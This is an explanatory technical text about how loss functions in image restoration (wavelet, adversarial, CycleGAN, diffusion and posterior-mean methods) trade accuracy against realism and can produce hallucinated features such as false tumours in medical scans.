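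Developers still use feature losses, including with diffusion models. In the experiments of *LPNSR* (2026), squared error alone gave the highest pixel accuracy but the weakest visual quality. Adding LPIPS, a feature distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, markedly improved visual quality and slightly reduced accuracy. But according to *TUDSR* (2026), LPIPS can introduce artefacts. That model instead uses DISTS, a distance that compares the means and covariances of the features and so tolerates small geometric distortions. This tolerance works well for textures such as grass and gravel, but poorly for a forensic examiner who needs the exact position of a stripe.

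Wavelet losses keep track of position. A wavelet transform splits a picture into a coarse version and separate bands of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Korkmaz, Tekalp and Dogan, in *Training Generative Image Super-Resolution Models by Wavelet-Domain Losses*, compare the output and the true image band by band:

loss = Σⱼ λⱼ · ‖Wⱼ(x̂) − Wⱼ(x)‖₁

Wⱼ extracts one band, the double bars with the subscript 1 sum the absolute differences, and λⱼ is that band's weight. The basic version uses weights of 0.1 for the coarse band, 0.01 for horizontal and vertical detail, and 0.05 for diagonal detail.

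With squared differences, the posterior mean would remain the best output for any positive weights, because the transform is linear. Absolute differences can change the best output. For the three patterns in the earlier example, the simplest wavelet transform produces the same coarse value and puts each pattern's detail into a different band. Each detail value is zero in two of the three patterns, so its median is zero and the result is plain grey, which at least has the right brightness, unlike the 200, 0 / 0, 0 produced by pixel medians.

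Korkmaz and colleagues used their loss in a GAN, alongside terms that reward realism. Changing only the closeness term, so that it compared wavelet bands instead of colour values, raised PSNR on 100 test photographs from 24.8 to 25.6 decibels and barely changed the visual quality score. They found the weights by trial and error and say the best choice is difficult to determine.

### Rare details and unfamiliar scenes

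One of their test photographs contains the number 45. Seven earlier methods closed the gap in the lower part of the 5, turning it into a 6, while the network trained on wavelets kept the gap open. Two of the seven still had a higher PSNR on that part of the photograph, at 26.9 and 27.0 decibels against the wavelet network's 26.7. The gap covers so few pixels that closing it lowers PSNR very little.

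The penalty for missing a real feature is even smaller when the feature is rare. The false spot in the earlier scan example was 100 levels brighter than its surroundings and added 3.8 to the mean squared error. Missing a real spot of the same size and brightness adds the same amount. If one training scan in 1,000 contains such a spot, missing all of them raises the average loss by 0.0038, about as much as making every scan 0.06 levels too bright. Training will tend to do little to correct these misses while larger errors remain.

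Even a network that minimised the loss perfectly could hide a rare lesion. Suppose one training scan in 1,000 has this spot in a particular place, and a new measurement is 100 times as probable with the spot as without it. The posterior probability of the spot is only about 9%. Expected squared error is lowest when the output shows the spot at 9 levels instead of 100, and expected absolute error is lowest when the output leaves it out. In a clinic where one patient in ten has such a spot, the same measurement would imply a probability of 92%, but a network trained on the original scans would still show it at 9 levels. The posterior mean minimises squared error only on average, over scenes that occur as often as they did in training.

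Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers*, show how directly the output depends on the training images. They derived a formula for the output that minimizes squared error when a network treats all positions alike and uses only a small patch around each pixel. Each output pixel is a weighted average of pixels from the training images, with the most weight on those whose surroundings would best explain the measurement. On small pictures of faces, objects and clothes, trained networks typically differed from the formula by no more than about 6% of the brightness range. The match was weaker for unfamiliar images with little noise. Still, when a network trained on faces restored pictures of animals and vehicles, its output stayed reasonably close to the formula's, which was built only from fragments of faces.

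Shang and colleagues compared the effect of the training data with that of the loss. They trained denoisers with five different losses on artificial noise and tested them on photographs with real camera noise. Across the five losses, PSNR improved by only 0.8 to 3.7 decibels. Training on pairs of real noisy photographs raised that improvement to between 9.4 and 11.0 decibels. The networks trained on real noise did badly on strong artificial noise, where the loss mattered a great deal. The squared-error network reached 21.0 decibels, while the absolute-error network reached 11.2, below the 14.9 of the noisy photographs themselves.

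## Objectives that reward looking real

Plain grey is a good compromise between possible striped shirts, but anyone can see that it isn't a photograph of one. Adversarial training uses this fact. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks train on the same quantity:

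E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂))]

Here x is a real image, x̂ is the generator's output, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise the objective and the generator to lower it.

For any given generator, the best possible discriminator assigns each image the score

D = p(real) / (p(real) + p(output))

The pixel in the example is −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The program that minimised the 0-1 loss never produced a 0, and produced −1 and 1 half the time each. The best discriminator would therefore give −1 and 1 a score of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, and 0 a score of 1. The generator can now lower its loss by producing some 0s, and can keep improving until every value scores one half.

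With the best discriminator, the quantity equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The minimum is therefore −log 4, about −1.39, and Goodfellow and colleagues show in Theorem 1 that the generator reaches it only if its outputs have exactly the distribution of the real images. The program without 0s gets −1.24.

The theorem assumes a generator and discriminator of unlimited capacity. The convergence proof also requires the discriminator to reach its optimum at every step. Real networks meet neither condition. A generator that trains too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse, turning many random inputs into the same image.

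### The right distribution and the wrong scene

A generator that reaches the objective's theoretical minimum can still get every scene wrong, like the earlier program that returned random photographs. Suppose half of all shirts have vertical stripes and half have horizontal ones, wide enough for the small photograph to show their direction. A generator that swaps the two directions gets every shirt wrong, but it still reaches the minimum because it produces exactly the right mix.

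A conditional adversarial loss prevents this by also showing the discriminator the measurement. The discriminator must then distinguish real pairs (x, y) from generated pairs (x̂, y). A horizontal shirt paired with a small photograph of a vertical one never occurs among the real pairs, so the swap no longer works. More generally, p(x, y) = p(x | y) · p(y), and p(y) is the same for real and generated pairs. If the two kinds of pair have the same distribution, the outputs must therefore follow the posterior for every measurement that can occur.

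Bendel, Ahmad and Schniter (2022), in *A Regularized Conditional GAN for Posterior Sampling in Image Recovery Problems*, start from a version of this loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Averaged over measurements, the distance between the posterior and the generator's distribution equals

max over D of E[D(x, y) − D(x̂, y)]

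where D can now be any score that does not change too steeply from one image to the next. For the smudged licence plate, a generator that brought this to zero would print 0 in half of its runs and 1 and 8 in a quarter each.

Generators rarely learn to produce the full range of images that fit a measurement. A training set usually contains only one true image for each measurement, and Bendel and colleagues argue that training therefore doesn't reward the generator for varying its output. It can learn to ignore its random numbers and produce the same crisp 0 every time. *Deep unfolding of MCMC kernels* (2026) likewise reports that training on a conditional adversarial loss alone typically leads to this kind of collapse. Running the generator repeatedly to estimate its uncertainty would then give a misleading answer.

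One attempted cure adds the squared difference between the true image and the average of P outputs. For one pixel, the expected value of that term is

(mean output − posterior mean)² + (variance of outputs) / P + (posterior variance)

The middle term is smallest when all the outputs are the same, so this remedy makes the collapse worse. Bendel and colleagues instead used absolute error plus a reward for spread among the outputs. They proved that this objective produces outputs with the posterior's mean and covariance if the pixels are independent and Gaussian. Real images meet neither condition, so they tuned the size of the reward during training. In accelerated MRI and in filling in missing parts of faces, their network beat earlier conditional GANs and two diffusion-type methods on every score they tested, and it produced images about 10,000 times as fast as the diffusion-type methods.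 But a mean and a covariance do not determine a posterior with separate peaks, such as one divided among 0, 1 and 8.

Many enlarging networks do not use a conditional discriminator. In *Does Diffusion Beat GAN in Image Super Resolution?*, Kuznedelev, Startsev and colleagues (2024) trained a large GAN whose discriminator takes only the enlarged picture as input. The generator has no random input, so it produces one output per photograph. Its loss is the sum of absolute error and an adversarial loss. Only the absolute error compares the output with the true image of the same scene. The adversarial loss pushes the output towards looking real, whether or not it matches that scene.

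### Tumours that follow the training set

Conditional losses need pairs, and developers often have none. A hospital may have one type of scan from some patients and another type from others. CycleGAN, the design behind the photographs and maps in the earlier example, needs only two unpaired collections. Its outward network F and return network G each have an ordinary adversarial loss, and a cycle-consistency loss penalises inexact round trips:

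‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁ + ‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁

But if F swaps the direction of the stripes and G swaps it back, every round trip is perfect, so the cycle loss is zero.

Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested what this can do to a medical image. They used 1,700 slices of synthetic brain MRI, half of them with tumours, with 1,400 for training and 300 for testing. Each slice had a FLAIR and a T1 version, which show the same tissue with different contrast. The networks had to turn FLAIR into T1. The researchers set the share of tumours among the T1 training images at 11 levels from 0 to 100%, and at each level trained one network with each of three losses, for a total of 33 networks. A separate classifier with 80% accuracy then labelled each translated test slice as showing a tumour or not.

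| Loss | Training images | Tumour share in the FLAIR training set | Effect of changing the T1 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | unpaired | always 50% | The more tumours in the T1 set, the more the classifier found in the outputs |
| Conditional adversarial | paired | same as in the T1 set | Steadier diagnoses, but the pixel error changed with the share |
| Absolute error | paired | same as in the T1 set | Least change, with a clear failure on tumours at 0% |

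The CycleGAN result follows from the theorem. If half of the FLAIR slices show a tumour and none of the T1 slices do, F can match the T1 distribution only by erasing every tumour. If all the T1 slices show one, F has to add a tumour to every healthy brain. Even if half of the T1 slices show one, so that the proportions match, the adversarial loss would not penalise F for putting tumours in the wrong patients' images.

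The conditional loss should be much less sensitive, because a tumour that is clearly visible in the FLAIR image stays probable under almost any prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the amount of capacity its discriminator uses for tumours still depends on how common they are. Absolute error failed when the training set contained no tumours, because the network had no examples of how to translate one. It still worked on healthy slices when every training slice had a tumour, probably because those slices also contained plenty of healthy tissue. The classifier did not detect all the changes. In some slices that it diagnosed correctly in all 33 versions, the tumour seemed to fade when the share of tumours in the training set was low and grow when it was high. The adversarial losses produced more of these errors than absolute error did.

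Some of the difference between the three losses in the experiment must come from the data, so the results don't cleanly rank them. CycleGAN had unpaired images and a deliberate mismatch between its two collections, while the other losses had paired images and matching shares. The mismatch is still realistic for unpaired training, since a hospital might well collect its T1 scans from a cancer ward and its FLAIR scans from elsewhere.

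Only one network was trained for each loss and share, so it is unknown how much a second training run would differ. The classifier also makes errors, and if they fell equally on both groups, it would find tumours in 20% of healthy slices even after a flawless translation. The trend across 11 networks is therefore more convincing than the percentage for any one of them. Cohen and colleagues advised against letting doctors interpret such translated images directly without tools to verify the translation. The theorem supports that advice for unpaired training, whatever the exact percentages.

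### Information hidden in the output

Once F has erased a tumour, G still has to restore it to keep the cycle loss low. The visible image no longer shows where the tumour was, so F has to encode its location some other way. Chu and colleagues found a faint signal in CycleGAN's maps that carries this kind of hidden information about roof colours and trees.

Further tests showed how flexible the code was. The researchers added a tree to a grass field in an aerial photograph, made a second copy with the tree elsewhere, and recorded how each edit changed the generated map. The changes spread far beyond the tree's location. When the researchers added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees. They could also compute a faint pattern that, when added to almost any map, made G produce an aerial photograph of their choice. The required pattern became weaker as training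 went on, which suggests that G was becoming sensitive to fainter signals. A small cycle loss is therefore poor evidence that the visible part of an output is right.

Developers can block the signal by adding noise to the intermediate image, blurring it or compressing it during training. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) used a filter that removes the finest wave patterns from generated microscope pictures of cell nuclei. Networks trained on these pictures to outline nuclei did better than networks trained on pictures from an ordinary CycleGAN. But a filter cannot make the round trip possible when the second type of image cannot visibly show information from the first. For example, an aerial photograph does not show the town names printed on a map.

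*StegoGAN*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the hidden information its own channel. When a map becomes a photograph, a small extra network scores each internal feature from 0 to 1 by how much it lacks a counterpart in photographs. Only features with a counterpart go into the generated photograph. The rest, such as town names, go separately to the network that rebuilds the map, and a little noise added to the photograph destroys anything still hidden there. In the other direction, the network that turns photographs into maps receives town names from a real map during training, so it can satisfy the discriminator without learning to invent names. After training, the network runs without this extra input and produces maps without text.

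Wu and colleagues tested the design on brain scans in a version of the earlier experiment. All 800 source scans used for training were healthy, while 60% of the 800 target scans showed tumours. On 335 healthy test scans, a tumour detector measured a per-instance false-positive rate of 22.7% for CycleGAN and 4.2% for StegoGAN. In a second test, they raised the share of training maps with motorways from 0 to 65%. CycleGAN drew more false motorways as the share rose, while StegoGAN drew none.

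These results confirm that CycleGAN also adds features common in the target set when it is used on real scans. They are less informative about the opposite error, omitting real features. The test scans contained no tumours, so Wu and colleagues could not measure whether StegoGAN would keep a real one, and a network trained to treat tumours as having no counterpart might well leave it out. They also acknowledge that "unmatchable" is subjective. A setting controls how readily the model treats features as unmatchable, and the value that makes the images look better also lets through more false features.

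### Why a diffusion model does not blur

Diffusion models have no discriminator, and their loss looks like one that ought to blur. Kuznedelev and colleagues write it for super-resolution as the average of

‖ε − ε̂(noisy image, y, noise level)‖²

where ε is the noise that the developers added and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean image, because the program knows the noisy image and the proportions of the mixture. With squared error, the best estimate is again a mean, taken over all the scenes that fit both the measurement and the noisy image. At the start, the noisy image is pure static and adds no information, so the network's best estimate is the same blurred posterior mean that a regression network would produce.

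A regression network stops there. A diffusion program uses the estimate only to take a small step, and then asks for a new estimate from a slightly less noisy image. Consider a single pixel of the striped shirt, equally likely to be 0 or 200. Write these values as −1 and 1, and the noisy value as u = √γ · x + √(1 − γ) · ε, as before. Bayes' rule then gives a best estimate of

tanh(√γ · u / (1 − γ))

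where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Here are four moments from an invented run, with the estimate converted back to brightness:

| γ | Noisy value u | Best estimate of the brightness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 105 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 121 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 161 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 200 |

The first estimate is nearly grey, and the last is as bright as a real stripe. In between, the noisy value moved towards the bright side by chance, and each later estimate reflected this. If u had been −0.5 at the third of these moments, the estimate would have been 39, and the pixel would most likely have ended up black. Every estimate is an average over the scenes that are still possible, and by the end only one remains.

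The same estimates contain enough information to reproduce the whole distribution. At each noise level, the direction in which the probability density of noisy images rises fastest is called the score, and for one pixel it equals

(√γ · best estimate − u) / (1 − γ)

*Unifying and extending Diffusion Models through PDEs for solving Inverse Problems* (2025) derives the corresponding result for a network that also receives the measurement. Trained on pairs of scenes and measurements, the network learns the score of the posterior, and following that score from noise back to a clean image gives a sample from the posterior. A network that left out one of the possible scenes would have a higher loss, because its estimates would be wrong whenever that scene came up in training.

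### What a model trained on pairs can claim

At best, a conditional diffusion model's output is a random draw from the posterior. That is a much stronger guarantee than an unconditional adversarial loss provides, but the output can still differ from the true scene. For the smudged licence plate, a perfect model would print the right digit 37.5% of the time (0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²), while a program that always printed 0 would be right 50% of the time. Realism reduces accuracy here, but the user can run the model again and see that the digit could also be a 1 or an 8.

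The posterior also depends on how often each digit appears in the training data, so the model would print 0 in half of its runs even if the police photographed all three digits equally often. A scene that never occurs in training has a prior of zero, so by Bayes' rule its posterior is also zero, however strong the evidence for it.

Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, ran almost exactly this test. They trained a conditional diffusion model to translate between types of MRI scan using only scans of healthy brains, then gave it scans of brains with tumours. The model turned the tumours into healthy-looking white matter. A program that outlines tumours in the translated scans scored 0.194 for overlap with the real tumours, where 1 is a perfect match. Cohen and colleagues saw the same failure when they trained with absolute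 error on data containing no tumours, but the diffusion model's output looks more convincing.

Kim and colleagues also tested when the tumours disappeared during generation. They added noise to the true image and had the model complete it from different stages. Late starts preserved the tumours, so the loss must happen in the early and middle steps, as one would expect if those steps determine which scene the model generates. Their remedy uses a separate detector to find the unfamiliar region, generates that region separately, and merges it with the rest near the end. This raised the overlap to 0.590, or 0.670 with hand-drawn outlines. It can only help where the measurement shows something unusual enough for the detector to find.

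The learned posterior depends on the forward model too. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (2025) points out that a model trained on pairs is tied to one measurement process and must be retrained from scratch if that process changes. Users may not realise that it has changed. In *Tackling Hallucination from Conditional Models for Medical Image Reconstruction with DynamicDPS*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a change on networks that enhance brain scans from weak, cheap scanners. When the test scans had lower contrast or resolution than the training scans, the PSNR of a GAN fell from 27 to 17 decibels and that of a regression network from 28 to 24. The networks also drew false folds in the brain's surface. The PSNR fell only from 27 to 26 for a diffusion model that had learned only what good scans look like and took the measurement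 into account while producing each image. None of the models that did badly was a diffusion model trained on pairs, but that design also depends on the forward model, so the same argument applies.

### Whether diffusion models invent less

Real networks only approximate the score, so they make errors that the ideal model would not. In the example of the black or white pixel, the best estimate has to switch abruptly from dark to bright near the end, with a slope of about 100 at u = 0 when γ = 0.99. A network that learns a gentler slope can leave the pixel grey, which no real shirt contains. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes hallucinations to this excessive smoothness, which gives probability to regions where there are no real images. Its training method steepens the score and makes hallucinations less common, but does not eliminate them. *Local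 Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes hallucinations to unstable regions where the model introduces extra directions of variation, and links these regions to six-fingered hands and misaligned eyes.

Both explanations concern images that look wrong. But an image of a shirt with horizontal stripes looks realistic even if the real shirt's stripes are vertical, so a more exact score would not remove this error if the measurement did not determine the stripes' direction.

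Comparisons with GANs do not give diffusion a clear advantage either. Kuznedelev and colleagues suspected that diffusion models had done better in earlier comparisons partly because they were larger and trained longer. They gave both designs almost the same network, with 600 to 700 million weights, and the same 17 million training images, and trained each until people stopped noticing any improvement. For fourfold enlargement of photographs that had been shrunk but not otherwise degraded, the diffusion model had slightly better pixel accuracy, at 26.7 decibels against 26.0, but the GAN scored better on LPIPS and people preferred its pictures. With more complicated damage, the two were about equal. These tests measured general quality, though, so they provide little evidence about how much content either model invented.

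Siddiqui, Friebel and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI-Based Histological Staining*, used a task where the harm from invented content can be measured. Pathologists stain liver tissue with a dye called Sirius Red to see how much of the tissue is collagen, a sign of scarring. The researchers trained five kinds of GAN and one diffusion method on unpaired images to turn pictures of a routine stain into Sirius Red pictures. They tested 54 combinations of method, network size and amount of data, and compared the share of collagen in the artificial pictures with that in real stained sections from the same five mice.

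The average collagen error ranged from 0.8 to 17.1 percentage points. Among the best versions of each method trained on all the data, diffusion had the largest error, at 5.1 points, compared with 0.8 to 4.3 for the GANs. Siddiqui and colleagues do not conclude that diffusion is worse in general, because they trained every model from scratch and five mice are too few to rank methods with similar errors. The evidence is stronger that looking real was a weak guide to getting the collagen right. Across the 54 combinations, the rank correlation between a standard realism score and the collagen error was 0.55. Two sizes of CycleGAN scored almost the same for visual similarity to the real stain, but their collagen errors were 0.8 and 8.5 points.

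Siddiqui and colleagues also trained ten copies of each selected model from different random starts, to test whether differences between the copies' outputs would reveal doubtful images. These differences were usually smaller for the diffusion models than for the GANs. For the diffusion models, however, they did not correlate with the error in a round trip back to the original stain (−0.03), while for the GANs the correlation was between 0.50 and 0.66. Even the GAN correlations call for some caution, because a network can keep its round-trip error low by hiding information in the image.

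## The tradeoff between accuracy and realism

Losses that reward closeness keep the average error low but often produce images that look unreal. Losses that reward realism tend to have the opposite effect. It would be natural to hope that a better network could have both, but Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a limit no network can pass. They express it with the perception-distortion function:

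P(D) = min d(p(real), p(output)), over all programs with E[Δ(x, x̂)] ≤ D

Here d is a measure of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation, and is zero when they are identical. P(D) is the best realism a program can achieve with an average distortion of at most D, and lower values mean better realism. The programs may use any method, including random choices, but they receive only the measurement.

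### Why the curve falls

P(D) is easy to calculate for the striped shirt with four equally likely patterns. A plain grey image always has a squared error of 10,000. A crisp pattern has an average error of 20,000, because its stripes are exactly right a quarter of the time (an error of 0), one pixel off a quarter of the time (40,000), and in the wrong direction half the time (20,000).

A program that prints crisp patterns for a share q of the photographs and grey for the rest has an average error of 10,000 + 10,000q. If it uses all four patterns equally often, its total variation distance from real shirts is 1 − q. No other program does better, which gives

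P(D) = 2 − D / 10,000, for D from 10,000 to 20,000

The best judge can spot every fake at 10,000, but is right only 75% of the time at 15,000 and half the time at 20,000.

Blau and Michaeli's Theorem 3 states that, in the general case, P(D) never rises as D grows, and that it is convex if d is convex in its second argument, as total variation and most other common measures are. Convex means a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it.

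The best achievable realism cannot get worse as D rises, because raising D admits more programs and excludes none. To show that the curve is convex, suppose we toss a fair coin for each photograph to decide whether to run the best program at D₁ or the best at D₂. The average distortion is at most halfway between D₁ and D₂. The outputs are an even mixture of the two programs' outputs, so, because d is convex, their distance from real images is at most the average of the two programs' distances. The best program at the halfway distortion must do at least as well, so the curve there lies on or below the straight line joining its points at D₁ and D₂. The same argument with a biased coin covers the other points between them.

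The proof holds for any choice of Δ, so a tradeoff can arise for feature distances as well as pixel errors. But the theorem is also consistent with P(D) being zero everywhere, which happens when the measurement determines the scene. Accuracy and realism conflict when the most accurate program's outputs have the wrong distribution, as they do for the shirt. Because P(D) is convex, it then keeps falling until it reaches zero, and it is steepest at the accurate end, where a small gain in accuracy means the largest loss of realism.

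### Moving along the curve

One way to choose a point on the curve is to train a GAN with a combined loss:

loss = distortion + λ · adversarial loss

A larger weight λ favours realism. Blau and Michaeli trained networks with λ between 0 and 0.3 to remove heavy noise from handwritten digits, and as λ increased, the outputs changed gradually from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. One network's outputs had the same squared error as the MAP estimate but were far more realistic, so the MAP estimate lies well away from the limit. For the shirt, the best output would change abruptly from grey to crisp stripes as λ passed a certain value, because P(D) is a straight line.

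They also compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold, on a standard set of 100. They plotted each method's distortion against its NIQE score, an automatic measure of how natural an image looks, making one plot for each of six distortion measures. Every plot was empty in the corner for methods that are both very accurate and very realistic. Near that corner, methods that did better on one score did worse on the other. The theorem predicts this pattern, but the plots can't show exactly where the limit lies, because they include only methods that people had built by then. Until about 2016, all the methods were at the accurate, unrealistic end.

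### Perfect realism for twice the error

A program that samples from the posterior, the distribution of true scenes given the measurement, produces perfectly realistic images. For each measurement, its outputs have the same distribution as the true scenes, so the two distributions also match over many measurements.

Its squared error is also easy to find. For a given measurement, the true pixel x and the output x̂ are independent draws from a posterior with mean m and variance V. Therefore

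E[(x − x̂)²] = E[(x − m)²] + E[(x̂ − m)²] = V + V = 2V

The cross term is zero because the draws are independent. The posterior mean achieves the lowest possible error, V, so a random draw has exactly twice the minimum error for every measurement. Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 10 · log₁₀ 2, or about 3 decibels. Blau and Michaeli prove in Theorem 4 that perfect realism never requires a larger increase in error than this. Among their 16 methods, the most realistic ones had nearly twice the squared error of the most accurate ones.

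Sometimes perfect realism requires a much smaller loss of accuracy. Suppose the scene is a single number x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and y = x + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Half of the variance in y comes from noise, so the posterior mean is y/2 and the posterior variance is 0.5.

| Output | Squared error | Variance of outputs | Right distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
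| Posterior mean, y/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Rescaled posterior mean, y/√2 | 0.586 | 1 | yes |
| Random draw from the posterior | 1.0 | 1 | yes |
| Random draw from the prior, ignoring y | 2.0 | 1 | yes |

The posterior mean varies less than the scenes because it stays closer to zero. Multiplying it by √2 raises its variance to 1 and gives it exactly the same distribution as the scenes. The squared error is then 1 + 1 − 2/√2, or about 0.586, only 17% above the minimum.

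Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact curve for squared error when the measure of realism is the Wasserstein-2 distance. It differs from the ordinary Wasserstein distance in averaging squared distances and taking the square root at the end. Their formula holds for any distribution of scenes:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)², for P from 0 to P*

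D* is the squared error of the posterior mean, and P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of posterior means and that of real images. The formula holds because the squared error of any output is D* plus the average squared distance between that output and the posterior mean. Making the outputs realistic therefore increases the error by the average squared distance the program has to move the posterior means. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the Wasserstein-2 distance is the difference between their standard deviations. In the example, P* is 1 − 0.707 = 0.293, so D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586, and no perfectly realistic program can have a lower squared error than the rescaled mean.

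For the shirt, the full factor of two in error is unavoidable. Freirich and colleagues show that a posterior draw is the best realistic output when the measurement fixes some components of the scene exactly and carries no information about the rest. The small photograph is such a measurement, because it gives the average brightness but no information about the pattern. They expect most practical problems to be less clear-cut, which would allow realistic outputs with less error than a posterior draw.

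The squared term also means that partial realism adds little error. In the Gaussian example, going halfway to perfect realism raises the error only from 0.5 to 0.521. At any intermediate level of realism, the best program outputs a weighted average of the posterior mean and the best realistic output. Freirich and colleagues tested this by blending the outputs of two image-enlarging networks, one accurate and one realistic. The blends came closer to the estimated limit than the 12 methods in the comparison. However, the researchers estimated realism from patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so the test could not show whether whole pictures made sense.

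A blend that is halfway by this measure may still look fake to everyone. The blend halfway between plain grey and vertical stripes is 150, 50 / 150, 50. Its squared error is 12,500, but it doesn't look like any real shirt, so by total variation it is no more realistic than grey. The most suitable program therefore depends on how realism is defined.

### Starting from the posterior mean

The rescaled mean in the Gaussian example suggests a general recipe, which Freirich and colleagues proved optimal: find the posterior mean, then move it as little as possible until the outputs have the right distribution. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024), in *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow*, turned this into a training method. They first train a regression network with squared error. Then they add a little noise to its output to get a starting image z, and mix z with the true image x:

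mixed image = t · x + (1 − t) · z

A second network takes the mixed image and t, which lies between 0 and 1, as input and learns to predict x − z, again with squared error. To restore a new photograph, the program starts from the regression output plus a little noise and moves in small steps along the directions the second network predicts. In the Gaussian example, the result is exactly y/√2 if no noise is added.

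Ohayon and colleagues proved that if the program adds no noise and each starting image leads along a unique path, the outputs have the right distribution and a squared error no larger than that of posterior sampling. The shirt violates the second condition because every path would start from the same grey square, and a unique path cannot end at four different patterns. The added noise separates the paths, but its strength needs careful tuning because too much raises the error and too little makes the images less realistic.

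In a test on 3,000 artificially damaged faces, their method had the highest PSNR of 11 methods, at 26.4 decibels, and the best FID, a common estimate of the distance between the distributions of outputs and real images. The methods differed in network design and training, so they also compared methods using the same architecture. In most tasks, their method had clearly lower error than posterior sampling, with similar or better realism.

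*Synthesizing Accurate and Realistic T1-weighted Contrast-Enhanced MR Images using Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (2025) applied the method to brain scans that normally require an injected contrast agent. Compared with the regression network alone, it lowered FID by about 69% and raised the squared error by about 27%. A radiologist can't tell from those averages whether the bright areas are in the right places.

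### Whether realism forces hallucination

Researchers often link the tradeoff to invented content. Kim and colleagues, for example, write that an emphasis on realism can induce plausible but incorrect structures, and that this reflects the tradeoff. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The measurement has lost information, so several realistic scenes fit it.
2. Real images are full of detail, so a realistic output must supply what is missing.
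3. The added detail does not come from the measurement, so it is sometimes wrong.

*OTTER* (2026) gives an example from tests of a new method for restoring damaged photographs. When the method and its competitors enlarged a photograph of an irregular surface, they all produced surface patterns that differed from those in the original.

Regev Cohen and colleagues turned this reasoning into a theorem in *Looks Too Good To Be True*. They use a stricter test of realism, in which the judge also sees the measurement, like a conditional discriminator, so a perfect program must match the posterior. In place of squared error they use uncertainty, which they define as the entropy power of the error:

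N(x̂ − x | y) = exp(2h/n) / (2πe)

Here h is the entropy of the error once y is known, and n is the number of pixels. Entropy power measures how widely the errors spread, and for one normally distributed pixel it equals the variance. The inherent uncertainty of a problem is N(x | y), the spread of the scenes that are still possible given y.

The central step is an inequality from information theory. Given y, the output and the scene are independent, so

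N(x̂ − x | y) ≥ N(x̂ | y) + N(x | y)

If realism is perfect, x̂ has the same distribution as x for each measurement. The two terms on the right are then equal, so the uncertainty is at least twice the inherent uncertainty. If realism is not required, the lower limit is the inherent uncertainty. Between these extremes, Regev Cohen and colleagues multiply the inherent uncertainty by a factor that rises from 1 to 2 as realism improves. Their theorem applies to any type of model, provided that the measurement does not determine the scene and that all the entropies exist and are finite.

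They also scored existing methods for enlarging photographs and filling in missing parts. No method combined very low uncertainty with very high realism, and uncertainty rose with distortion. But entropy is hard to estimate for large images, so their main measure of uncertainty was an upper bound, the geometric mean of the error's variances in different directions. The arithmetic mean of these variances is the squared error per pixel, apart from any systematic bias, so the measure should be closely related to distortion. Unlike the test in the theorem, the realism scores did not take into account the measurement each output was made from.

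The larger problem is that uncertainty in this sense measures spread, not false content. A network that always gives the same output for the same measurement adds no spread of its own, so it has the lowest possible uncertainty even if the output is wrong. The network that Iagaru and colleagues found turning a 4 into a 9 would score perfectly on that digit if it always produced a 9. A network that produced a 4 in half of its runs would score worse, although it would be right more often and the user could take its changing answers as a warning. The bound also gives no useful limit for the four shirts. A pattern with only four exact possibilities has an entropy power of zero, so the bound, which is twice that, is also zero.

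Li and colleagues also object on practical grounds that the measure describes a whole model and cannot be used to identify which part of an image is likely to be false.

### How much of the argument survives

The amount of information lost varies a great deal. If the noise variance in the Gaussian example falls from 1 to 0.1, the minimum error is 0.091 and the best realistic output has an error of 0.093. If it rises to 10, the two errors are 0.91 and 1.40. A posterior draw has twice the minimum error in both cases, but that is still a small error when the noise is low. Similarly, the clearer photograph of the smudged licence plate raises a perfect posterior sampler's chance of printing the right digit from 37.5% to about 83%. The theorems therefore give little reason to avoid realism when the measurement is good, although the forward model may prevent some details from ever becoming clear.

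The claim that a realistic output has to supply missing detail is less certain. In the Gaussian example, y/√2 has exactly the right distribution, even though the program only rescales y and makes no random choices. Outputs can therefore match real images as a group without random invention. This does not contradict Regev Cohen and colleagues, because a judge who saw y would notice that the output is always the same multiple of it.

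This example works because half the variance of y/√2 is amplified noise, which makes up for the variation that the posterior mean lacks. When the forward model discards information without adding noise, as in ordinary enlargement, there is no such noise to use. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2022), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, proved that the only perfectly realistic program whose outputs always agree exactly with such a measurement is one that draws from the posterior. This follows from Bayes' rule alone, because if the outputs have the same distribution as the scenes and produce the measurements in the same way, they must also have the same posterior. A perfectly realistic enlargement program with a lower error than posterior draws must therefore sometimes produce images that don't shrink back to the original small photograph.

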